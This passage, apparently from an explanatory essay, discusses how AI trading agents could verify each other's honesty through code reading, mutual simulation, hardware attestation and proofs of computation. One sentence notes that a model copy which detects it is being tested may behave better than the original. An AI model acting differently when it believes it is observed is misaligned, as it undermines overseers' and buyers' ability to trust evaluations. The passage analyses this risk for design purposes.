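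But the rule is fragile. An extra space in one program is enough to make both cheat, and agents from different companies will never be identical. Hadfield and Koh mention later work in which each agent bases its choice on a prediction of what the other will do. If each runs a copy of the other to find out, the copies may simulate each other forever. To prevent this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that each program be honest without checking with a small probability, and simulate the other the rest of the time. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average.

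Large language models fit this scheme badly. Nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters, so a trading partner would have to run a copy of it. If the copy detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than the original would. Owners would also hesitate to hand over an agent that could reveal the highest price they would pay. Two agents could instead send their code to a protected chip that reports only whether both will be honest, but the chip would still have to predict what they will do.

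The idea works best for short programs that control the whole exchange. An escrow program that swaps two tokens is already close to it, since both sides can read the published code and the ledger ensures that this code is what runs.

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The claimed model probably gave the tested answers | Later answers, and tests the seller recognised |
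| Attestation | Which program and model the chip loaded | Attacks on the chip, false data and poor work |
| Proof of computation | The published model produced this answer | Whether the model is good and its data true |
| Reading the code | What a simple program will do | Whether that code is really running, and anything outside its control |

Proving which program produced a report does not show that the report is good. Even if the seller of the $200 report on battery suppliers proves that a leading model wrote it under harmless instructions, the report can still be worthless, because the seller may have supplied a false list of companies or the model may have made a mistake.

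For some jobs, the buyer does not need to know which program ran. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a buyer can delegate tasks such as mathematical proofs without trusting whoever does them, because software can check the result. Open-ended research, however, requires either a trusted supplier or expensive supervision. Attestation is most useful for work like this, where the buyer cannot easily check the result and has to rely on how the same agent performed before.

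A marketplace could attach a fingerprint of the agent's model and instructions to every review, so that buyers know whether it describes the software they are about to hire or a version the owner has since replaced. Reviews of an old version should count for less in judging the quality of the work. Complaints of fraud should stay with the owner, who could otherwise clear its record by installing an update.
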